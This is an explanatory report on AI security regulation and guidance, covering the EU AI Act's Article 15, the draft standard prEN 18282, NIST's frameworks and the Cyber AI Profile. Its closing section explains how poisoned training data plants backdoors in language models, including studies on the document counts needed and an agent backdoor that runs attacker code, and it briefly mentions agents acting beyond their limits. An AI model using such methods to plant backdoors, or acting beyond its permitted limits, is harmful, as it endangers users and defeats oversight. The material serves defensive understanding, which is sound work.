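Two neighbouring articles cover much of the rest of trustworthiness. Article 10 requires the data for training, validating and testing a model to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the purpose. The provider must record where the data came from, examine them for biases that could lead to discrimination, and look for gaps such as the missing immigrant borrowers.

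Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. The Act also requires providers to keep overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, as when a loan officer approves every score she sees.

Articles 10 and 14 apply whether or not anyone attacks the system, but traceable data and human oversight also help against attacks, as in the bank example. A provider can reuse some of its work on those two articles for Article 15, but it has to document compliance with each article separately.

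### The draft standard

Laws such as the AI Act leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. According to a brief by the JRC, the European Commission's in-house research centre, systems developed to these standards gain a legal presumption of conformity once references to the standards appear in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standards is voluntary, but a provider who does not follow them must show compliance another way.

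In May 2026, CEN and CENELEC published prEN 18282, the draft standard for Article 15(5), as *Artificial intelligence: Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*. It defines cybersecurity for AI systems as the activities needed to keep a system resilient against "malicious third parties" who exploit its vulnerabilities to try to alter its use, behaviour or performance, or to compromise its security properties. The definition comes from one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles.

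Conventional cybersecurity for the supporting infrastructure "remains applicable" in substance, but prEN 18282 leaves it to other standards. The draft also states that it does not replace requirements on data governance, human oversight or fundamental rights. Of Polemi and Praça's layers, it covers the AI-specific one but not the foundational and sector-specific ones.

These exclusions make the standard easier to write and probably easier to test, but they also limit what a provider can prove with it. Under the Act, a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity only to the extent that it covers a requirement. Under the recital behind the draft's definition, providers should also take the underlying computing infrastructure into account where appropriate. If the bank followed prEN 18282 perfectly but left its loan database open to anyone who guessed a password, it would have no presumption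 of conformity for the database. The draft also has no normative references, so no other standard is a compulsory part of it.

The drafters set out the work in a sequence:

1. Determine the system's circumstances: its purpose, its surroundings and the assets that need protection.
2. Identify the vulnerabilities specific to AI.
3. Identify the threats that could exploit them.
4. Decide which of the resulting risks are relevant and which are acceptable.
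5. Select and implement measures.
6. Test them, for instance with simulated attacks.
7. Document the whole process, including instructions for users.

This feeds into the provider's general risk management instead of setting up a second system. That is sensible, because the bank should not have one committee accepting a risk that another is trying to remove.

The draft also allows for the fact that, as CEN and CENELEC acknowledge, some techniques for securing AI are less mature than others. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. Bezombes and colleagues had given the reason three years earlier, which was that much of the work on adversarial examples and poisoning was still active research, and results obtained under different conditions were hard to compare. A rigid list of required defences would become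 outdated, but the flexible approach means that two providers with similar models could justify quite different levels of protection. For most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list, including credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body would have to review the bank's justification before launch.

### Five threats and five kinds of measure

The draft takes its five classes of threat from the Act: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples (or model evasion), confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Model poisoning here means tampering with pre-trained components used in training, which the bank would face if it started from a model that a supplier had altered. Confidentiality attacks include extracting a system's training data, parameters or hidden instructions. Model flaws are weaknesses in the model itself, which the draft lists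 as exploitable by attackers.

None of the five classes covers attacks on availability, such as sponge examples. The omission is odd, because CEN and CENELEC count the loss of availability as a cybersecurity incident. The Act may still cover these attacks, since it says that measures must "include" those for the listed threats, and paragraph 5's general requirement for resilience against attempts to alter performance is broader than the list. After the five classes, the draft covers threats to generative models in a separate clause of about a page. That seems brief for a standard that providers will use from 2027, when many high-risk systems may contain a language model, though the draft does define both direct and indirect prompt injection.

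For each of the five classes, the draft has separate provisions for prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. CEN and CENELEC define detection as identifying actual or attempted attacks, for example by monitoring the system's behaviour or looking for unusual data. Control means limiting or managing the consequences of attacks over time, so that the system can keep running at an acceptable level of risk. In their ordinary sense, prevention keeps an attack from succeeding, response deals with one in progress, and resolution repairs the damage and its cause.

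The example of the dishonest broker, who varies his clients' applications until they score above 0.80, can show how the five work together. The measures in the table are examples, not provisions of the draft.

| Kind of measure | What the bank might do | Where the measure sits |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Train the model on manipulated applications with the correct outcomes attached | In the model |
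| Detect | Raise an alert when a large share of one broker's clients score just above the cut-off | Around the model |
| Respond | Suspend the broker's account and send his pending cases to loan officers | Infrastructure and around the model |
| Resolve | Remove or correct the input that he exploited, retrain, and review the loans already approved | In the model and governance |
| Control | Cap the total value of loans that the system can approve through any one broker without review | Around the model |

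The distinction between response and control is the hardest to keep. Suspending the broker is a response to a particular attack, while the cap is a control that is always in place and limits the loss from attacks nobody has noticed. If each bad loan costs the bank €8,000 and the cap lets 20 unreviewed loans through, the broker can cost the bank at most €160,000 before a person reviews his file.

The table also shows why a provider can't meet paragraph 5 with a better model alone. Most of these measures are outside the model's weights, and the last one, a cap, would work even if every attempt to harden the model failed. But a cap wouldn't help if someone stole a copy of the model, so the bank would have to go through all five again for confidentiality attacks. The draft likewise has separate provisions for each class of attack, from data poisoning to model flaws.

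### Whether model flaws are a security matter

Four of the five classes involve someone doing something to the system, but a flaw can exist without an attack, as it does in the model that underrates recent immigrants.

The Act does not define a model flaw, and the wording of paragraph 5 can be read as requiring measures against the flaws themselves or only against attacks that exploit them. On the first reading, much accuracy and robustness work would count as cybersecurity, and paragraph 4 would lose much of its purpose. CEN and CENELEC lean towards the second reading. The introduction to their draft lists "exploitation of model flaws" among the threats, and a clause on testing concerns the exploitation of a model or algorithm.

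There is still a reasonable case for treating flaws as a security matter. Security engineers routinely fix programming errors before anyone attacks them, because an error that an attacker could use is a vulnerability even before anyone finds it. If the bank could treat a weakness as an accuracy problem until the first attack, its security fixes would always come too late to prevent that attack.

But most errors of a statistical model are of little use to an attacker, and Bezombes and colleagues point out that no machine-learning system gets everything right. Treating each wrong score as a vulnerability would overwhelm the security team with cases it has no special skill to fix. It might also encourage the bank to treat its unfairness to immigrants as a cybersecurity problem, and the reviewers would then look for an attacker when none was involved.

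Suppose the bank's model treats an empty "years at current address" field as a sign of stability and adds 0.05 to the score. In an ordinary quarter, this is a small defect in accuracy, since 20 of 10,000 applicants leave the field empty by mistake and the extra 0.05 lifts only two of them over the cut-off. The defect becomes a method of attack when the broker discovers it and tells every client who would score between 0.75 and 0.80 to leave the field empty.

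A model flaw belongs under cybersecurity when someone could gain by triggering it deliberately, and the bank should check for this before release. Other flaws still need attention under Article 10 or Article 15(4). In the empty-field example, one correction to the model serves both purposes.

### What "malicious third parties" leaves out

The draft deliberately excludes accidents from its definition of cybersecurity, but other provisions are less strict. CEN and CENELEC define a cybersecurity incident as an event that compromises, or could compromise, confidentiality, integrity or availability, and they define integrity as accuracy and completeness. A clerk who mislabels 500 records makes the training data less accurate, so the mistake seems to count as a cybersecurity incident even though protecting against it doesn't count as cybersecurity. This may do no harm in practice, since the bank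 has to investigate before it knows whether the clerk or a rival made the changes, but it does make statistics about "incidents" hard to interpret.

Article 15 refers to "unauthorised third parties", while the draft's definition refers to "malicious" ones, and the two terms also cover different people. A student who gets past the bank's login page out of curiosity is unauthorised but perhaps not malicious. The dishonest broker is malicious, but the bank gave him an account and authorised him to submit applications. A cautious provider would plan for both kinds of people, since that is easier than proving later that an attacker fell outside a definition.

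Insiders are a harder case, because a data scientist at the bank who adjusts the model to favour her cousin is not obviously a third party. The draft's general definition of an attack would cover her, since it includes any attempt to alter an asset or use it without authorisation, whoever makes it. It would be strange if the standard's measures excluded insiders, and CEN and CENELEC could remove the doubt by defining cybersecurity in terms of attacks.

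The definition also does not cover misuse by the bank itself. If the bank uses the model for a purpose the model was never fit for, such as deciding which tenants to evict, no outsider has exploited anything. The same is true, at least from the provider's perspective, when an AI agent breaks into a server without anyone having told it to.

CEN and CENELEC's draft also defines risk more narrowly than the Act does. In the Act, risk combines the probability and severity of harm, including harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. The draft's definition of cybersecurity risk, adapted from the Cyber Resilience Act, is based on "loss or disruption", and a note to it refers to harm to an organisation. Suppose a rival poisons the bank's data so that the model wrongly refuses loans to 300 immigrants. The bank loses the interest on 300 loans and might rate the loss as minor, but the harm is far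 more serious for a family that can't buy a van for its business. The draft's introduction recognises that attacks can lead to harm to safety, health or fundamental rights, so a provider who reads the whole document has reason to count the harm to families, but one who relies on the definition alone may not count it.

### The companion standards

CEN and CENELEC have left the omitted topics to other standards in the same programme. The European Commission requested separate standards on risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. JTC 21 has combined some of these. Its draft *AI Risk Management* (CEN and CENELEC, 2026) went out for comment in the same month as the cybersecurity draft.

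| Requirement in the AI Act | Standard | What it would cover at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | Listing the ways the model could harm applicants and deciding what to do about each |
| Data quality and bias (Article 10) | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | Finding out which borrowers are missing from the training data |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (Articles 12 to 14) | prEN 18229-1 | Recording decisions and letting a loan officer overrule a score |
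| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15, paragraphs 1 to 4) | prEN 18229-2 | Measuring error rates and planning for a broken data feed |
| AI-specific cybersecurity (Article 15, paragraph 5) | prEN 18282 | Defending the model against the broker and the rival |
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | Naming the people who approve each new version of the model |

The request covers fundamental rights through risk management and the rules on bias, rather than through a separate standard. Under Article 27, lenders that use AI to score people's credit also have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it.

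The quality management standard is the furthest along. CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) announced its approval in June 2026 and described it as addressing risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity together. This lets the bank coordinate these areas under one standard, though a management standard mostly covers who does what and when. It can ensure that one person tests the model for evasion and another tests it for bias, but it can't define a good result for either test.

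The separation that worried Bezombes and colleagues has therefore happened, but within one committee, which lowers the risk of contradictory standards for robustness. The provider still has to notice when the results conflict, such as when a defence against evasion raises the error rate for immigrants.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Providers of some AI products can also satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of hardware and software products that connect to a device or a network. That law requires manufacturers to design products securely, handle vulnerabilities and supply security updates. It applies in full from 11 December 2027.

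Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a product that is also a high-risk AI system counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements on three conditions. The product and the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities must both meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements. The EU declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer formally takes responsibility for compliance, must also demonstrate the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act.

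Because of the last condition, manufacturers cannot use this route to avoid addressing AI-specific threats. According to a recital, manufacturers of such products should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks in their risk assessments. A vendor of loan-scoring software, for example, could not qualify with secure passwords and timely updates if it ignored evasion attacks. The route covers only cybersecurity, so the vendor would still have to meet the AI Act's requirements for accuracy, robustness, data and human oversight.

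The bank in the example can't use this arrangement because it built its model for its own use and never put a product on the market. It would have to satisfy paragraph 5 directly. For conventional security, it would follow the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks since January 2025. Two lenders with identical models can therefore be subject to different security laws if one bought its model and the other built it.

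Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are only starting to appear. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* gives 18 November as the first one's publication date. Bezombes and colleagues described another shortcut to compliance, a certificate under an EU cybersecurity certification scheme. The final AI Act also recognises such certificates, but when Bezombes and colleagues wrote in 2023, nobody had officially requested a scheme for AI.

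### A baseline for security alone

The UK took a different approach, publishing a voluntary code of practice in January 2025 that covers only the cyber security of AI. Its 13 principles run from making staff aware of threats to disposing of data and models safely. ETSI, the third official European standards body, developed the code into a technical specification and then into a full European Standard, EN 304 223. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* describes the standard as baseline requirements that apply from design to the end of a system's life, and as the first globally applicable European Standard for AI cybersecurity.

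ETSI's standard covers more of conventional security than prEN 18282 does. Its principles include securing the infrastructure and the supply chain, tracking assets and installing updates. A small company could therefore use it as a single checklist for much of what Polemi and Praça put in their first two layers. It also has a principle on human responsibility for AI systems, which fits a security standard because oversight can reveal attacks.

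The bank could follow all 13 principles of EN 304 223 and still refuse loans to immigrants who would repay them, so customers shouldn't treat compliance as proof of trustworthiness. The standard is also not one of those CEN and CENELEC are writing for the AI Act, and following it does not by itself give the bank a presumption of conformity with Article 15.

### The postponed dates and the enquiry

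The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, and the two bodies missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The final amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets fixed dates instead. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council, where the member states' governments sit, approved it at the end of June.

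The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, respectively. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties and timetables.

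The next step for prEN 18282 is the result of its public enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. CEN and CENELEC sent the draft out on 7 May 2026 and planned to publish the standard on 12 January 2027. Germany's standards body, DIN, took comments until 15 July, according to its *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The Parliament's October timeline gives no result for the enquiry and lists only the quality management standard as published, with the rest still in development.

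To make up time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards which receive a positive vote in the enquiry can skip the formal vote that normally follows. Comments made during the enquiry are then deferred to the next version of the standard, so the first edition could appear with its wording unchanged even if a national body objected in July that the meaning of "model flaws" was unclear or that insiders were missing from the definition of cybersecurity.

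The standard may also come later than January. The quality management draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), entered its enquiry on 30 October 2025, and the finished standard came out about a year later. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would appear in spring 2027, leaving the bank perhaps seven months to test its model against the final text. The Commission would still have to cite the standard in the Official Journal before it created a presumption of conformity. The duties would begin on 2 December 2027 even if the standard were later still, and the bank would then have to show without it that its defences were appropriate.

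## NIST's frameworks for AI risk and for AI cybersecurity

In the United States, NIST also covers trustworthiness and cybersecurity in separate documents. They are guidance, not law, so following them creates no presumption of legal compliance like the one in the EU. The AI Risk Management Framework covers all the qualities that make an AI system trustworthy, including security. NIST is preparing three further publications with detailed advice on security. The Cyber AI Profile describes the security results an organisation should aim for, a series of control overlays will set out measures for achieving them, and a taxonomy names the attacks and the defences against them. NIST intends organisations to use these documents together.

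Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses a model to decide which patients to see first. The model reads the nurse's arrival note and the patient's vital signs, then scores the patient's risk of needing intensive care within a day from 0 to 100. Staff immediately see anyone who scores above 60. The hospital trained the model on 400,000 past visits. Nurses tend to write shorter notes when they work through an interpreter, and the model treats a short note as a sign of a mild complaint, so it underestimates the risk for patients who speak little English.

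### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST divides the management of AI risk into four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern applies to the whole organisation and supports the other three, which mostly concern particular systems. An organisation can take the functions in any order and should repeat them as a system changes, though NIST expects most to start with Map once they have some governance in place. The four functions contain 72 outcomes, each a short statement of what the organisation should have achieved.

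| Function | What NIST asks for | What the hospital might do |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policies, assign responsibility and encourage staff to take risk seriously | Give the chief medical officer authority to suspend the model |
| Map | Establish the system's purpose, its setting, the people it affects and the harm it could do | Ask the nurses, who point out that notes made through an interpreter are short |
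| Measure | Test the system for the risks found and keep track of them | Compare how often the model misses seriously ill patients in each language group |
| Manage | Decide which risks matter most, act on them and watch the results | Send every patient who needs an interpreter to a senior nurse until a retrained model does better |

The hospital has to measure each group separately because the overall rate can hide a low rate in one group. Of 1,000 seriously ill patients who arrive in a year, 100 might need an interpreter. The model would flag 72 of those 100 and 810 of the other 900, or 90%. Its overall rate would be 88%, which would meet a target of 85%. If it also flagged 90% of the patients who need an interpreter, it would flag 18 more patients a year.

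The hospital can find this problem by using the framework, but that doesn't guarantee it will fix it. NIST sets no limit on the gap an organisation may accept, so the hospital could record the difference, judge it tolerable and keep using the model. Finding the problem also depends on somebody thinking of the right group. If no nurse mentions interpreters during Map, the hospital may never separate its results by interpreter use during Measure.

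"Secure and resilient" is one of the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and NIST treats it similarly to the others. One outcome under Measure is that the organisation evaluates security and resilience and documents the results, and another is that it does the same for fairness and bias. NIST mentions adversarial examples, data poisoning and model theft as common security concerns. It refers readers to other guidance, including its Cybersecurity Framework, for how to address them. The hospital would learn from the AI framework that it should check its model's security, but not which servers to lock down or how.

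NIST's revision of the framework may change how much of it covers groups of patients. In July 2025 the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Even if the new edition includes less about fairness, the hospital would have reason to act, because a model that misses 28 of every 100 seriously ill patients in one group is not valid for that group.

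### The Cyber AI Profile

The Cybersecurity Framework, which NIST updated to version 2.0 in 2024, is a guide to managing security risks in any organisation. It has six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. These break down into 106 subcategories, each describing a result, such as protected and tested data backups. NIST uses the term "community profile" for a version written for a particular industry or technology.

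*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adds advice for AI to the 106 subcategories in three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, their data and their supply chains, so it would apply to the triage model. "Defend" covers using AI for cybersecurity, for example to sort the alerts that reach the hospital's security team. "Thwart" is about attackers who use AI, perhaps to write convincing emails to the hospital's staff. Only Secure deals with protecting AI systems in general, although Defend includes advice on protecting the AI tools that the security team uses.

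Each subcategory has a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational) in each focus area. Megas and colleagues acknowledge that these priorities are subjective and warn that "foundational" does not mean unimportant. The table lists their advice on four subcategories for the Secure focus area and where each measure acts.

| Subcategory | Advice for securing AI | Priority | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data inventories (ID.AM-07) | Record where training data came from and how they changed on the way to the model | 1 | Infrastructure |
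| Unauthorised software (PR.PS-05) | Restrict an agent's ability to run code, for example by requiring approval or confining it to a sealed-off environment | 2 | Around the model and infrastructure |
| Roles and responsibilities (GV.RR-02) | Decide who is accountable for the actions of autonomous systems | 3 | Governance |
| Incident response plans (ID.IM-04) | After an incident, reduce the model's access to data and tools, and restore a stable earlier version | 3 | Around the model and in the model |

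Accountability has the lowest priority under Secure but the highest under Defend, which is debatable. The high rating makes sense because an automated defender that can block network traffic could cut off a hospital ward. But an agent that books beds or orders tests could also do serious harm, so the hospital should know who is responsible for it before it starts work.

For many subcategories, Megas and colleagues found nothing specific to AI and wrote "standard cybersecurity practices apply". For stored training data, they list poisoning as a concern but say that the defences, such as encryption and backups, are the same as for other software. These defences would help if an intruder altered the hospital's records, but would not have stopped the loan broker who poisoned the bank's data with real loans. The advice on data inventories would help a little more, because the bank could at least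 trace the loans to one broker.

The draft profile offers little to the patients whom the triage model underrates. Megas and colleagues put considerations beyond cybersecurity out of scope, and since nobody has attacked the hospital, its security team has no incident to investigate. They do touch on the problem under ID.IM-01, on learning from evaluations, where they advise organisations to consider what biases their test data may contain and note that accuracy often doesn't fully reflect adequate performance. Elsewhere they give high priority to telling users about an AI system's known limitations. A careful security analyst who followed this advice might discover that the test data include few patients with interpreters. But they don't tell her to compare error rates between groups, and she may have no authority to retrain a clinical model.

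### Control overlays and the new taxonomy

The profile describes outcomes and lets organisations choose the measures to achieve them. NIST's catalogue of specific measures, Special Publication 800-53, contains more than a thousand security and privacy controls and enhancements. Federal agencies have to use it, and private organisations may. NIST also publishes baselines, which are sets of controls selected from the catalogue for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems.

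A control overlay adapts such a selection to a particular technology or use. It can add or remove controls, fill in details that the catalogue leaves open, and explain how a general control applies to the case. For example, the control on least privilege requires an organisation to give people and programs only the access they need. An overlay could apply this control to the triage model's weights file, so that the scoring program may read the file but only two named engineers may replace it. The overlay for predictive AI would cover the triage model. According to Megas and colleagues, NIST is also writing overlays for generative AI, single agents and groups of agents.

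NIST says the overlays complement the profile and also support adoption of the AI Risk Management Framework. They can give the hospital precise instructions for the security part of that framework, but better access controls don't improve how well the model reads short notes.

The hospital also has to know which attacks to expect so that it can choose among controls. NIST's taxonomy of November 2026, SP 2400-102 E2026, continues its earlier series on attacks against machine learning. Hamin wrote it with co-authors from NIST, Northeastern University, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs and the UK's AI Security Institute. The draft pairs attacks with ways to reduce or manage their consequences, and NIST wants it to give people who write standards and practice guides a common language. Megas and colleagues already cite the 2025 edition under many of their subcategories.

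The new edition's focus on agents reflects a change in what an attack can do. If an attacker manipulates a chatbot, the immediate result is a bad answer that a person may still reject. An agent might act on the same manipulation by deleting a file or sending a patient's records to a stranger. The separate index of attacks on agents would become important to the hospital if its triage system were allowed to assign beds as well as produce scores.

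### Theft of the triage model

Suppose a contractor stops working for the hospital and staff forget to close his account. He logs in a month later, copies the model's weights from a backup server and sells them.

Under the AI Risk Management Framework, the hospital should have considered this danger in advance. During Map, staff could have noticed that a model trained on patients' notes may reveal information about them, which makes its theft a privacy problem as well as a commercial loss. During Measure, they would have tested the model's security. But the framework doesn't list technical checks, so they could have tested the scoring program thoroughly and overlooked the backup server.

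The profile is much more useful here. Megas and colleagues advise organisations to treat a model as equal in sensitivity to its training data, so the weights would get the same protection as medical records. They also give high priority to limiting and reviewing access permissions, and a review would probably have found the contractor's account. Inside Privacy, a blog from the law firm Covington, lists the draft's further advice on what to do after an attack, such as setting criteria for confirming that an AI-related incident has occurred. The Cybersecurity Framework includes risks to individuals as well as to the organisation. This is wider than the draft European standard's definition of cybersecurity risk, and it gives the hospital a reason to consider the patients whose notes the model may reveal.

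The advice on recovery is less useful, because the hospital still has its own copy of the model and can't make the stolen copy secret again. It can close the account, inform the people affected and watch for attacks that exploit knowledge of the weights. An access review also wouldn't catch someone who copied the model through queries, as the bank's rival could have done. The hospital would have to look up model extraction in the taxonomy to address that threat.

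The profile also doesn't cover what happens if another clinic buys the stolen model. The model would give the same low scores to that clinic's patients who need interpreters, and the clinic wouldn't have the hospital's test results showing the problem.

### From "AI" to "SI"

Megas and colleagues' draft is still preliminary. NIST announced it in December 2025 and planned to release a fuller version, the initial public draft, during 2026. Comments on the preliminary draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three online working sessions in April and May. In a discussion paper for the first session, NIST (2026) revisited the three priority levels. In November the project page still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments".

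By then the page had a new title, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, though the draft itself keeps the old one. The page doesn't explain the change, but the dates suggest that a presidential order prompted it. The April discussion paper still uses "Cyber AI Profile", and in June NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof about the security of "AI systems". On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new wording appears the next month in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary advice from NIST and two security agencies, NSA and CISA.

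Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order applies to websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents. The order's stated purpose is to "reflect the transformative capabilities of these technologies". It gives the new term the old legal definition, which includes machine-based systems that "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The triage model therefore counts as super intelligence, even though developers normally use the term for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds.

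The change is a nuisance for people who manage compliance. Dickey, in *AI by any other name*, calls it a terminology challenge for governance programmes and says existing legal definitions are unchanged for now. Giella found agencies using both terms, sometimes on the same page. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", so a Californian hospital may have to file state rules on AI and federal guidance on SI under the same heading. Anyone looking for the profile's history has to search for both names, because the project page now describes the spring meetings as sessions on the Cyber SI Profile.

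### Duplicated work and gaps between teams

Inside Privacy expects the profile to be familiar to organisations that already use the Cybersecurity Framework. That helps the hospital's security team, but the hospital as a whole still has to run two frameworks, each with a function called Govern. NIST asks for an inventory of AI systems under the AI Risk Management Framework, and for inventories of software, services and data under the Cybersecurity Framework. Unless the two teams talk, the triage model will end up on two lists with different owners.

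NIST is addressing duplication mainly by mapping the documents to each other, and has promised that the finished profile will include mappings to the AI Risk Management Framework. Megas and colleagues left that framework out of the preliminary draft's references because it was under revision. Until both documents are ready, the hospital has to match 72 outcomes with 106 subcategories largely on its own.

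Gaps between the teams' responsibilities may be more dangerous than duplicated work. Suppose the model's detection rate for seriously ill patients with interpreters falls from 72% to 60% in a month. The clinical quality team assumes that nurses have changed how they write notes. The security team has received no alert, so it doesn't investigate. But an intruder could have caused the same fall by tampering with the data before the last retraining. The teams can also hinder each other. If the security team restricts access to patients' language records, it may lock out the analysts who compare error rates.

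Megas and colleagues call collaboration between legal, technical, procurement and governance teams "essential", and they want the profile to help AI and cybersecurity specialists understand each other. This is good advice, but it leaves open who should investigate the fall to 60%.

NIST has gone further in its work on incidents. More than 400 people attended a workshop on 14 May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on it that covers both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. The October advice from NIST, NSA and CISA likewise applies the Cybersecurity Framework to agents that exceed their limits when no attacker is involved. Handling both kinds of incident together makes sense because staff often don't know the cause when they first see the damage.

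The workshop report also lists clearer responsibilities as future work, but only those of model developers, deployers and users towards one another. Inside the hospital, the chief medical officer could settle the matter by requiring both teams to examine any unexplained change in the model's error rates.

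## Data poisoning and accidental data errors

An attacker who tampers with training data can change how a model behaves in a few situations without changing its overall error rate. Neither of the hospital's teams would then see a drop in accuracy to investigate. The attacker may not have to break in, because developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Developers also introduce errors into their own data by accident, and some measures against poisoning catch these errors too.

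### How a model learns a hidden behaviour

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, an algorithm runs through billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token a little better. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, selected dataset, for example to make it answer questions or refuse dangerous requests.

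Suppose a few hundred training documents contain the same odd phrase, always followed by gibberish. A model predicts those documents better if it produces gibberish after the phrase, so training adjusts its weights to make that more likely. Almost no other document contains the phrase, so training on clean text does little to undo the effect. The model now has a backdoor. It writes normally until a prompt contains the phrase, known as the trigger, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to type it by chance.

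### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for data science and AI, published the largest pretraining experiment on poisoning up to that time. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The models trained on a standard 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. At that ratio, the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

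The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the standard amount of text. This gave 24 combinations, and they ran each one three times.

The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. To measure this, the team compared the perplexity of each model's output after 300 clean passages with that of its output after the same passages followed by the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes harder to predict, and an increase of more than 50 meant that the output had visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase ended above 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size.

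The models didn't all react identically, despite the term "near-constant". In a chart published by Anthropic, 250 documents produced an increase of about 240 in the smallest model and at least 400 in the others. With 500 documents, the four model sizes were hard to tell apart.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They planted a backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo that made it answer in German instead of English. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make the trigger work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

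### Why the number matters more than the percentage

The poisoned pretraining documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens the smallest model trained on, and about 0.00016% of the 260 billion the largest model trained on.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. The last column of the table shows how many documents the attacker would have needed if success had required 0.0035% of the data at every size.

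| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.0035% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

Because the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs is nearly constant, a developer who doubles the training text doesn't make the attack any harder, and has twice as much text to check. If the attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the text instead, large models would be better protected because they train on more of it. At the 0.1% used in one earlier experiment, poisoning the largest model here would take about 155,000 documents.

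Spot checks don't help much either. If the documents in the largest dataset averaged 1,000 tokens, the dataset would contain 260 million of them. Someone who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of coming across a poisoned one.

Accidental errors usually have no common trigger, and the damage they do depends on their percentage of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity was roughly C × ε^a, where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. In a simple, smooth theory of training, a would be 2, so halving the corruption would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured values of a were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues tentatively attribute to the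 way finite training time limits what a model learns from rare, extreme examples. The damage still shrinks towards zero as errors become a smaller part of the data. For example, a clerk's 500 wrong labels would do a great deal of damage in a dataset of 1,000 loans but very little in one of ten million.

### Limits and later studies

Gibberish is a low-stakes failure and easy to teach. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours, such as writing vulnerable code. Souly and colleagues also didn't show that their main backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that developers do before release, and their smaller tests suggest that a simple backdoor may not. Between 50 and 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and longer fine-tuning almost removed it from Pythia, an open model.

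A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous backdoor, which makes an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used only clean data to train them as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor survived the clean training. When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned and the trigger was a string that could occur in an ordinary request, the largest model issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest.

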